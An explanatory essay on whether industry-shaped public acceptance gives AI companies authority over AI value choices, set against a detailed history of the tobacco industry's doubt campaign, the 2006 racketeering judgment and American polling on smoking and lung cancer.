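# Public acceptance shaped by industry: what tobacco, leaded gasoline and social media imply for AI

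## What is the argument from tobacco, leaded gasoline and social media?

Some writers argue from the history of tobacco, leaded gasoline and social media that the public's present acceptance of artificial intelligence deserves suspicion. All three products gained wide public acceptance while the companies that sold them worked to keep the public at ease, and all three later lost much of that acceptance. The most ambitious form of the argument concerns whether people's acceptance of an AI system's values gives the company that chose those values any right to choose them.

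### What a company decides when it builds an assistant

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for help with a business plan for a new tobacco company. The assistant could write the plan, refuse, or first ask whether anyone ought to be selling tobacco. People disagree on moral grounds about which response is right, but the assistant has to choose one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published its answer. Its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces this request as an example. The Spec allows the assistant to go straight to a structured plan but not to dwell on the need to justify the business ethically.

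AI value choices are decisions about what an AI system will say, refuse, favour or treat as right. The company that builds the system usually makes them. OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to its Model Spec and that a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. It also collects comments from the public and has changed the document in response. OpenAI expects to need the Spec even when models are smarter because, it says, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics.

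The current Spec dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the text around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. The revision dropped most of the old guidance on style but kept objectivity as a firm default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer one from what they might like to hear.

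In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example of how this default works. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. In the good answer, the model reports what the decision's supporters and critics think, while in the bad one it quietly takes the side it assumes the user is on. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

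OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports. The Spec therefore records what the company has decided, and a given ChatGPT answer may still depart from it.

Anthropic, a rival company, has a similar document for its assistant, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants Claude "to have good values" in the way a person can have them while also being very good at a job. On politics its choice resembles OpenAI's. In a passage that learntechmaury quotes in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to lean towards balanced information and generally not to volunteer its political opinions. Either company could instead have built an assistant that argued openly for one moral outlook, and some people would prefer that.

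### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the right to make such choices is a question of legitimacy, a word with two easily confused meanings. An authority has sociological legitimacy when people believe it is entitled to decide. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word in roughly this way when he studied why people obey rulers. A researcher can measure sociological legitimacy with a survey, without judging whether the people surveyed are right.

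An authority has normative legitimacy if it is actually entitled to decide, whatever people believe. The philosopher John Locke was making a claim about normative legitimacy when he argued in the seventeenth century that a government has rightful power only over people who have consented to it. A king whose subjects all revere him has full sociological legitimacy, but whether he has normative legitimacy depends on which theory of rightful rule is correct.

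In Locke's theory, consent can create a right to rule, so some attitudes of the governed bear directly on what the ruler may do. A defender of an AI company could similarly argue that people have accepted the system, including its values, and that their acceptance gives the company a mandate. Whether this argument works depends largely on what "accepted" means.

### Three senses of acceptance

Accepting a product can mean believing that it is safe or good, approving of it (for instance, thinking that shops are right to sell it), or only using it or putting up with it. Imagine three smokers in 1950. One thinks cigarettes are harmless. Another suspects they do some harm but thinks adults should be free to enjoy them. The third would like to stop but smokes a pack a day anyway. Sales figures don't distinguish between them, although the third accepts cigarettes only in the weakest sense.

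With AI too, an employee whose firm has installed an assistant may use it every morning without thinking it reliable or being glad it exists, so the number of weekly users is weak evidence of belief or approval. Accepting the product in any of these senses is also not the same as sociological legitimacy, which is a belief about who may decide. Someone may trust ChatGPT, like it and use it daily without having heard of the Model Spec, and so have no view on whether OpenAI was entitled to write it.

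### When acceptance is manufactured

Most of what companies do to make their products acceptable is harmless. The argument is only about manufactured acceptance, meaning acceptance produced largely by those who profit from it, by means that work whether or not it is warranted. One test is whether the same effort would have worked just as well if the product had been dangerous. A company that hides a bad safety trial, for example, can reassure people who have reason to worry, which it could not do by publishing the trial.

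Ordinary advertising is a mixed case under this test. An advertisement that gives a true price or mileage figure offers a reason to buy, while a picture of a handsome man smoking would sell a deadly cigarette as well as a safe one. But buyers know that an advertisement comes from the seller, and they can usually compare it with what doctors, newspapers and rival firms say. While those other sources work properly, advertising alone seldom produces most of the public's confidence in a product. Manufactured acceptance typically involves interfering with those sources, so that people who look for an independent check find one the seller has already tampered with. The company conceals its own findings, or it pays for a doubt campaign, an organised effort to make a well-supported finding of harm look unsettled.

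### Who has drawn the precedent for AI

Seth Baum made an early, cautious version of the comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). He asked whether companies might one day use doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, the way tobacco companies had used doubts that smoking causes cancer. Baum distinguished scepticism meant to understand a question from scepticism voiced for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He traced the profit-driven form of the second kind to the 1950s dispute over smoking. He found nothing on that scale in AI in 2018. Most of the sceptics he reviewed seemed to be arguing in good faith, though he saw hints of other motives, such as a wish to protect the field's reputation and funding.

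Baum expected such a campaign to work unusually well if it came. The people best placed to judge the danger would be the computer scientists building the technology, whereas outside researchers had done most of the work on smoking and disease. The danger was also hypothetical, so evidence could not easily settle whether it was real. Some of the companies, including Facebook and Google, also ran the channels through which much of the public gets its information, which no cigarette maker did. Baum also foresaw the opposite tactic, in which a company voices concern about AI to look responsible and so avoid outside control.

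*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares AI companies' hold over safety research with the tobacco industry's interference in medicine, but acknowledges that the analogy has limits because some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the risks of their own products. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes that difference its main point. When cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, they chose to call for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies take a radically different approach by flooding public debate with possible future dangers.

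In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) argues that companies have lied to the public many times to sell products, and that there is no reason to presume the AI industry is different. She also argues that much suggests AI companies are knowingly misleading people. Her evidence includes the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies in which societies acted too slowly on signs of harm. Tobacco companies still publish medical research, long after the public came to regard their practices as harmful, and she takes this to show how hard it is to regulate even an industry with a terrible reputation. She extends the comparison to the technology industry's funding of researchers.

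Fewer writers have used leaded gasoline as a precedent. Douglas Sackman's article "Where Are We Driving?", presented by the American Historical Association (2026), starts from the additive that cured engine knock in the 1920s and later polluted air and soil. Sackman argues that people should ask what problems AI might cause as well as which ones it promises to solve. *AI and Gasoline* (Weinstein, 2026) compares the way large technology companies are deploying generative AI to the addition of lead to fuel.

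### The argument in steps

Baum and Hiscott were concerned with regulation and the quality of evidence. Neither tried to determine who may choose an AI system's values. An argument about that question needs more steps, which are roughly as follows.

1. People offer public acceptance as a ground of a company's authority to make AI value choices.
2. In the cases of cigarettes, leaded gasoline and social media, the producers cultivated public acceptance of their products.
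3. In each case that acceptance reversed when independent information arrived.
4. Acceptance of AI, and of the values built into it, is forming under similar conditions.
5. So that acceptance gives the companies little authority to make AI value choices.

The closest thing to an example of the first premise is a survey that OpenAI ran. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, that they "largely agree with the Spec", and that the company made changes where they did not. OpenAI introduced the work by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. A defender of OpenAI could cite this agreement in support of a mandate, but people can agree with a rule without believing that OpenAI may write it, and reporting the survey result does not in itself amount to claiming that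 right.

"Reversed" in the third premise means a lasting loss of acceptance in public opinion, use of the product, law or scientific judgement. Acceptance can fall in one of these areas but not another. A legislature may ban an additive that most drivers never thought about, and people may think less of a platform but keep using it. "Similar conditions" in the fourth premise means chiefly that the company profits from being accepted and holds much of the evidence about its own product, so outsiders have trouble checking it.

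### The evidential and the authorising reading

The conclusion can mean two things. On the evidential reading, public acceptance of AI is weak evidence that the companies' value choices are good. Acceptance is evidence of quality only to the extent that people are more likely to accept a good product than a bad one. Suppose a company's value choices are as likely to be good as bad. If the public would accept good choices 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 30 per cent of the time, acceptance raises the probability that the choices are good from 50 to 75 per cent. If the company became so skilled at winning acceptance that the public would accept bad choices 85 per cent of the time, acceptance would raise that probability only to about 51 per cent.

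The evidential reading relies on the third premise. The reversals are supposed to be cases in which independent information exposed a fault the public had missed, which would show that the public can accept bad products at a high rate. The reading also needs the fourth premise to apply this result to AI. Who caused the public's mistake matters little here, because acceptance of an assistant would also be poor evidence if people accepted it only because nobody had yet studied it. To get from weak evidence to the conclusion about authority, the reading must also assume that a company's right to choose depends on its choosing well.

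On the authorising reading, a company cannot gain authority from public acceptance that it produced itself, even if its choices are good. Suppose a company hides unfavourable research about its assistant, the public comes to trust the assistant, and ten years later an independent review finds that the assistant's values were excellent from the start. The company was lucky and its users were well served, but on this reading they never gave it a mandate, for much the same reason that a signature obtained by fraud does not bind the signer even to a fair contract.

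The authorising reading does not need the third premise, since it would apply to cigarettes even if they had turned out to be harmless. It needs the first premise, which supplies the claim of authority it is meant to defeat, and the part of the fourth which says that the companies that benefit are themselves producing the acceptance of AI. The second premise provides precedents for that but cannot establish it. Most importantly, the reading needs a moral principle that is not among the premises. The usual candidate is the philosopher Bernard Williams's Critical Theory Principle, which says that acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

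Either reading can be true without the other. If a well-informed electorate freely votes for a foolish policy, most people would say the government has the authority to carry it out, even though the vote was a poor guide to the policy's merits.

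## How did cigarette makers keep the question of harm open?

Cigarettes are the best documented of the three cases because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. Those papers record a campaign that began in December 1953 and lasted more than forty years. Throughout the campaign, the companies publicly maintained that nobody had proved smoking causes disease and that scientists needed to do more research.

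### The evidence that alarmed the companies

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust or road dust. In a 1950 paper, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill tested whether tobacco was responsible. *Blowing Smoke*, an online exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reproduces part of the paper. They used a case-control study, in which researchers question people with a disease and similar people without it to find habits more common in the first group. Doll and Hill estimated that after the age of 45 the risk of lung cancer rose in proportion to the amount smoked. People who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day ran perhaps 50 times the risk of non-smokers, though they called these figures "admittedly speculative".

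Ernst Wynder, who had started his research as a medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar American study a few months earlier. Graham at first doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. He kept smoking until 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

A case-control study cannot by itself rule out a third factor, such as an inherited trait, that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. An animal experiment partly solves this problem because the researcher decides which animals to expose. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and their colleague Adele Croninger reported that they had painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the backs of mice and many had developed skin cancer. Mouse skin is a poor stand-in for a human lung, but the press covered the result widely.

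### The plan of December 1953

On 14 December 1953 the heads of every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, as Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. A 1953 paper from the firm's files defines the job: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it".

The companies also agreed not to compete on health. According to a planning memo quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), no manufacturer would suggest its product was less risky than the others, for example by claiming that a filter, toasting or a longer butt made it less likely to cause "you-know-what".

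Until then cigarette advertisements had often made claims about health. SourceWatch's *A Review of Health References in Cigarette Advertising 1927-1964* describes a collection of these claims that Brown & Williamson compiled, including L&M's 1953 slogan "Just what the doctor ordered". The claims were misleading, but firms that competed on health had a reason to hint that their rivals' cigarettes were worse. To the extent that the companies kept their agreement, smokers lost one of the usual checks on a seller's claims, which is what its rivals say about its product.

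### What the Frank Statement promised

On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. It reached an estimated 43 million people, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text with its list of sponsors.

The companies began the advertisement by conceding that doctors "of professional standing" had carried out the mouse experiments. In the text given in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, the companies added that they did not think anyone should ignore serious medical research merely because its results were inconclusive. They then cited "distinguished authorities" as saying that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the experts disagreed about which was responsible, that nobody had proved smoking was among them, and that the statistics could equally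 well implicate other features of modern life.

The companies then said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and to pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would manage the research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

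Some of this was defensible in January 1954. The federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the end of that period, so a reader who concluded that experts still disagreed was correct. The promises mattered more in the long run. They gave worried smokers a reason to wait for the results, which meant trusting cigarette makers to pay for honest research.

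### How true research can mislead

The Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, paid for research on a large scale. But in 1960 its first scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, testified in court that it had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke. The alarm about smoking had come from animal experiments and from epidemiology, the study of disease across populations. Little rejected animal experiments, which he thought relevant only to animals, and the Committee funded no epidemiology.

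In a conversation with Peter Galison, the historian of science Robert Proctor says that the Council spent about $450 million between 1954 and the 1990s and supported more than 7,000 papers (Galison and Proctor, in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*). Most of the money went instead to basic work in fields such as virology, genetics and immunology, and some went to studies of other hazards, including radon, carpet fumes and workplace exposures. Much of this science was excellent, and scholars with Council funding won at least ten Nobel Prizes. Proctor says that the Council generally left its scientists free to publish whatever they found.

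Honest work of this kind can mislead people even when every study is correct. Suppose a funder knows that smoking causes 90 of every 100 lung cancers, but pays for fifty studies of radon, workplace dust and inherited risk, and none of smoking. Other institutions produce ten studies of smoking. The fifty funded studies are well designed, and none of the sixty contains an error. Someone who follows the subject in the newspapers will still read about other causes five times as often as about cigarettes, and will probably conclude that smoking is one possible cause among many.

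A referee who checked any one of the fifty grants would find a reasonable question and a sound method. The bias is in the choice of questions, and someone would see it only by comparing the whole list with the questions that most needed answering. Even the full list doesn't prove that the bias was deliberate, since a government agency acting in good faith might also spend heavily on virology and genetics. The best evidence of purpose comes from the industry's private papers. Proctor reports that the people writing them called the Council a "front", a "shield" and "a successful defensive operation".

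The research spending helped the industry whatever the scientists found. The companies could cite their own support for research as evidence that the question was unsettled. Galison points out that critics who objected then seemed to oppose further inquiry. The grants easily meet the test for manufactured acceptance. They would have reassured smokers equally well however deadly cigarettes were, because the companies avoided funding the studies most likely to reveal the danger.

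According to evidence at the later federal trial, the industry's joint bodies also ran "special projects" meant to produce favourable findings and expert witnesses for use in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (JAMA, 1995) examined how the companies' lawyers helped choose research. Proctor's point about scientific freedom fits the general grants better than these projects. In *Inventing conflicts of interest*, Brandt argues that the whole campaign depended on giving university scientists a conflict of interest, which let the companies create a scientific controversy when the published evidence was already compelling.

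Publicists then had to get the controversy into the papers. In 1968 a Hill and Knowlton executive advised an industry magazine that its most important stories were the ones casting doubt on smoking as a cause of disease. He suggested headlines with words such as "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!", as ColdType's *Cancer for Christmas!* (2017) reports.

### Filters and "light" cigarettes

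Filter tips could reassure smokers who did not believe the industry's experts. Companies sold filters heavily in the 1950s, and smokers wanted to know whether they worked. Consumer Reports (1955) ran its own laboratory tests of whether filter cigarettes delivered less nicotine and tar than plain ones. When Newsweek ran a cover story on smoking and health in November 1963, its back cover carried an advertisement for Kent cigarettes "with the Micronite Filter". Two months later James Hundley, the Assistant Surgeon General, said there was no evidence that filters had reduced the hazards of smoking at all.

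Manufacturers next sold cigarettes as "light" or "low tar". Many have tiny ventilation holes in the filter. When a testing machine puffs on such a cigarette, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke, so the machine records little tar. But people dependent on nicotine take more puffs, inhale more deeply or cover the holes with their fingers or lips until they get their usual dose, and they take in more tar with it. Evidence summarised by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit indicates that the manufacturers knew this by the late 1960s and early 1970s, and for a time understood it better than regulators or public health scientists did. They still promoted the cigarettes as "health reassurance" brands to smokers thinking of quitting.

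Light cigarettes are a clearer case of concealment than the Frank Statement. In 1954 the companies could point to a real scientific disagreement, but they knew things about light cigarettes that outsiders did not. They were also selling a remedy for a danger they said was unproven. Smokers who accepted the medical evidence and switched to a light brand for that reason were acting sensibly, given what the companies had let them know.

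### What company staff wrote in private

The companies' knowledge grew over time and differed from person to person. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, later said that many officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to prove false. But that same year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers in North America and reported that all but one believed smoking causes lung cancer. By 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming". He noted that the company had left much of its own data unpublished because the data concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent.

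Senior people outside the laboratories also wrote frankly. On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote a memo assessing the damage that a coming government report on smoking might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as a sign that top executives knew of the dangers by then. "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," Yeaman wrote, and he described the company's business as selling an addictive drug. SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive* adds that he proposed a "lavishly funded" new research organisation to show concern about disease. *Nicotine and addiction*, a study of papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent company, also found that officials wrote openly about addiction in the early years.

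The most famous document, a nine-page proposal from 1969, contains the line "Doubt is our product." It described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. Secondary accounts disagree about which company produced it, but the archive details in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* point firmly to Brown & Williamson. The proposal is in that company's collection, numbered next to a memo in which John Burgard, a Brown & Williamson vice president, ordered the work. The individual author is less certain, but SourceWatch names Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor at the company, as "an educated guess".

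The 1969 proposal is strong evidence that staff at a cigarette company planned to create public controversy to sell cigarettes, five years after a government committee had declared the question of harm settled. The company went on to develop advertisements on these lines for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups. People often read the proposal as a confession that its writers knew cigarettes were deadly, but the writers may have believed otherwise. They wrote that they hoped to "put across the real facts", and a neighbouring page of objectives calls the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction".

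The Tobacco Institute, the companies' joint publicity and lobbying organisation, worked in the same way. In 1967 company heads approved its plan to buy space for the industry's case and to survey opinion before and after, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library (2015). In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Institute, told its president that the industry had used one "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. SourceWatch quotes him as saying it consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". A year earlier, however, the chairman of Philip Morris had gone further, saying on national television that the company did not believe cigarettes were hazardous.

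### The 2006 racketeering judgment

In 1999 the United States government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two industry organisations under a federal racketeering law. The case was civil, so the companies risked court orders rather than criminal punishment. The trial lasted nine months, and the court received almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006 Judge Kessler ruled that the defendants had run a joint scheme to defraud smokers.

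Kessler found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they designed cigarettes to keep people addicted, and that they marketed to young people. She also found that they had falsely presented light cigarettes as less risky, and had suppressed research and documents to keep the public from learning the truth and to protect themselves in lawsuits. The government failed to prove one allegation, that the companies had deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

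The remedies were modest compared with the findings, because the appeals court had already ruled that the law allowed only orders to prevent future violations. Government lawyers had asked for $14.5 billion, mostly for a programme to help people stop smoking, and health groups had proposed spending up to $108 billion. Kessler concluded that she could order neither, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and required the companies to keep making their litigation documents public and to publish corrective statements on the subjects they had misled people about. These orders did not apply to Liggett, which had broken with the other companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the authorities.

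In 2009 three appeal judges unanimously upheld most of the judgment. They dismissed the two industry organisations from the case and sent four points back to the lower court. One concerned the companies' subsidiaries, according to FindLaw's *US v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), and another concerned displays in shops. Murray Garnick, a lawyer for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, told The Washington Times (2009) that the companies still disputed the court's conclusions. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

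The two sides then fought for years over the wording of the corrections. In 2015 the appeals court held that Kessler could not make the companies announce that they had deliberately deceived the public, because that statement concerned past conduct and the law covered only future violations. The companies still had to disclose that they had intentionally designed cigarettes to ensure addiction (Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015)). In 2017 the same court objected to another phrase because it implied something about how the companies had sold cigarettes in the past (Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017)).

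The statements appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement, and on company websites and cigarette packs the following year, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network. In them, the companies told smokers what cigarettes do but did not admit that they had set out to deceive them, which is the fact that matters most on the authorising reading of the argument.

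### How the campaign broke down

The campaign had largely collapsed before that trial began. Its first major setback came on 11 January 1964, when the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, released his advisory committee's report on smoking and health. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the ten members had reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles with help from over 150 consultants. They concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and far outweighs all other factors. The industry had approved the members' appointments, as LIFE magazine noted at the time, so it could not easily call the committee biased.

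The report settled the question for scientists, and Kessler later dated the consensus to it. It had much less effect on the cigarette business at first. The day after its release, the New York Times ran one article on the findings and another on the continuing rise in cigarette sales, while the president of the Tobacco Institute called for more research. Thirty years later, the heads of the tobacco companies still testified to Congress under oath that smoking was neither addictive nor a proven cause of cancer.

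Medical research could show that cigarettes kill, but finding out what company executives had known required the companies' internal documents. Merrell Williams secretly took documents from the law firm where he worked, which represented Brown & Williamson. Two lawyers passed them to Congress, and someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-tobacco campaigner in San Francisco. In July 1995 JAMA published a series of papers on this material, which *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced as a first look at the industry's inner workings.

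Jeffrey Wigand, a former Brown & Williamson employee, also spoke out in an interview with CBS. The network held it back in November 1995 for fear of a lawsuit, then broadcast parts of it in January 1996. Wigand alleged in the interview that the company's executives regarded cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society (1997).

The disclosures weakened the companies in court, where they had long relied on the common-knowledge defence, which held that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. State governments were by then suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998 the companies settled with the states for $243 billion, according to FindLaw's *The Federal Government's Reversal in Its Suit Against the Tobacco Industry*, and accepted a code of conduct. The states also made them close the Council for Tobacco Research.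 Anyone can now search some 14 million industry documents in the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. A shareholder took this statement as an admission that cigarettes cause illness. Four months after posting it, the company denied that it was an admission, in a letter sent on its behalf to the federal securities regulator.

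## Did the cigarette campaign change what people believed?

The companies' papers prove that they tried to keep people unsure about smoking, but not that they succeeded. The evidence on whether they did comes mainly from opinion polls. In the 1950s far more Americans had heard that cigarettes might cause lung cancer than believed it, and it took another quarter of a century for 80 per cent to believe it. It is hard to say how much of the delay the companies caused. They later used the same polls in court to argue that smokers had known the risk all along.

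### Hearing about the link and believing it

*North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) compiles American and Canadian polls going back to the 1940s. In January 1954 Gallup asked Americans whether they had recently heard or read that smoking may be a cause of lung cancer, and 82 per cent said yes. By June the figure was 90 per cent. Gallup also asked people whether they thought smoking was one of the causes, and in both months only 39 per cent said it was. So more than half of the people who had heard the reports were still unconvinced.

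In 1957, 77 per cent of Americans and 82 per cent of smokers said they knew of a new American Cancer Society report on smoking. George Gallup called this level of attention "a phenomenal figure in polling annals".

One of the compilers, Raymond Duch, has testified for cigarette companies about polling data, according to *The 'common knowledge' of Quebecers* (Callard, 2016). But his figures for the United States closely match Gallup's own account, *Nine of Ten Americans View Smoking as Harmful*, which Moore published after a 1999 poll. The table below combines the answers that Duch and colleagues compiled with Moore's figures for the share of adults who had smoked in the past week.

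| Gallup poll | Smoking is a cause of lung cancer (%) | It is not (%) | No opinion (%) | Smoked in past week, same year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39 | 29 | 27 | 45 |
| June–July 1957 | 50 | 24 | 26 | 42 |
| July 1963 | 53 | 22 | 25 | – |
| March 1964 | 62 | 17 | 21 | – |
| July 1969 | 67 | 12 | 17 | 40 |
| May 1971 | 71 | 16 | 13 | 42 |
| August 1977 | 81 | 11 | 9 | 38 |
| July 1990 | 94 | 3 | 2 | 27 |

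Gallup's page gives 41 per cent for January 1954, while Duch and colleagues give 39, probably because they count the 4 per cent of people whose answers Gallup did not record. Excluding those people raises the 39 to 41. The same adjustment raises Duch and colleagues' 1969 figure from 67 per cent to Gallup's 70.

Answers to other poll questions give a different impression of what people knew. In January 1954, 70 per cent of Americans told Gallup that cigarette smoking was harmful, and 60 per cent had said so in 1949, before the main cancer studies appeared. But Moore points out that "harmful" seems to have had a milder meaning then than it did later. For example, a smoker with a morning cough could call cigarettes harmful without expecting them to kill him.

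The lung cancer question was also easy to agree with, because it asked only whether smoking was "one of the causes". Someone who thought cigarettes were a minor factor, well behind car exhaust and heredity, could answer yes, so the belief figures may overstate how many people had accepted researchers' conclusions.

### Why belief stalled

From mid-1957 to mid-1963, the share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer moved between 44 and 55 per cent with no clear trend. It fell at first, from 50 per cent to 44 per cent by July 1958. The share who said smoking was not a cause rose from 24 per cent shortly after the American Cancer Society's report to 32 per cent five months later.

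This is roughly what one would expect if the doubt campaign were working. Later polls fit that explanation even better, because pollsters began to offer doubt as an answer. In January 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, the Harris poll asked whether smoking was a major cause of lung cancer or a minor one, or whether science could not yet tell. Forty per cent chose major cause, 21 per cent chose minor cause, and 39 per cent said science could not yet tell. In 1969, 27 per cent still gave the last answer. In 1974 and 1975, about one in five Americans told Harris that the link was unproven.

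These people held almost exactly the position the companies were promoting. In a 1966 federal survey, about six in ten men and women also agreed that the connection between smoking and disease was not yet proved because it was "only based on statistics", one of the industry's standard objections. But people could have formed these opinions without getting them from the companies. To measure the campaign's effect, a researcher would need to know what Americans would have believed without it, and the polls give no good way to find out.

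No poll measured belief before the campaign began. Gallup first asked for people's own opinion on lung cancer between 9 and 14 January 1954, days after the companies published the Frank Statement on 4 January. Over the next five months, awareness rose by eight points but belief did not change. This could mean that the advertisement worked, or only that people seldom change their minds about a habit because of a few newspaper reports.

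There is also no similar population that the companies left alone to compare with. Canada does not qualify, because Canadians followed much of the same media as Americans and the main Canadian cigarette makers are affiliates of multinational companies. Belief did grow more slowly in Canada than in the United States. Duch and colleagues put it at 38 per cent in Canada in 1954, 54 per cent in 1963 and 58 per cent in 1971.

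Doctors are a partial comparison, since they could read the research themselves. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) reviewed 57 papers covering 1949 to 1984. Doctors had once smoked much as other Americans did, but by the 1950s many had begun to question whether tobacco was safe. This suggests people with direct access to the evidence were harder to confuse. However, doctors also had more education than most smokers and saw people die of lung cancer, so the difference may have had little to do with the industry.

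Several other things could have kept belief low. Scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964, so the public's doubts in 1960 may have been sensible. Belief that smoking causes heart disease, for which the evidence was then weaker, also failed to grow, standing at 38 per cent in 1957 and 32 per cent in 1962.

Even the scientists who blamed cigarettes usually hedged. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* gives examples of them warning only against "excessive" smoking, including Wynder and Graham in 1950 and Surgeon General Leroy Burney in 1957. A pack-a-day smoker could accept these warnings and still conclude that they were meant for heavier smokers. As late as 1977, 38 per cent of Americans polled by Roper said cigarettes were harmful only in excess.

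Smokers also had their own reasons to resist the news. It is unpleasant to believe that something you do twenty times a day may kill you, especially if you have tried to stop and failed. A smoker in that position might seize on any doubt, whoever raised it. Addiction may therefore have made smokers more receptive to the doubt campaign, which makes the effects of the two even harder to separate.

The state of the science could account for much of the public's uncertainty before 1964, but not afterwards. The 39 per cent who said in 1965 that science could not yet tell are therefore better evidence of the campaign's influence than the plateau of the late 1950s, although some of them may simply not have followed the news. The companies probably slowed the spread of belief after 1964, but how many people they persuaded, and for how long, is unknown. Duch and colleagues do not estimate the campaign's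 effect, and the polls they collected could not yield a reliable figure.

### Why sales do not settle the matter

Smoking rates might seem a simpler way to judge the campaign. Blizzard reports in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* that the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 per cent from 1944 to 1972. It then fell steadily, to an average of 28 per cent in 1989.

Belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose by about 30 percentage points between 1954 and 1972, by which time most Americans accepted the link. The smoking rate hardly moved over the same period, so many smokers must have accepted the link and kept smoking. Someone who looked only at the smoking rate might wrongly conclude that the companies had kept the public reassured until the early 1970s.

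A change in belief may not have been the main reason smoking declined. Smoking began to fall soon after cigarette advertisements left radio and television in 1971, and it kept falling as governments and airlines restricted where people could smoke. Blizzard suggests that these restrictions may have reduced smoking more than teaching people about the danger did.

### The common-knowledge defence

Cigarette makers eventually used the early awareness figures to defend themselves against lawsuits. When smokers with cancer sued, the companies at first argued that science had not settled whether smoking was to blame. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* describes how they later argued nearly the opposite. Under this "common-knowledge" defence, they claimed that everybody already knew the danger, so companies had no need to warn smokers about it.

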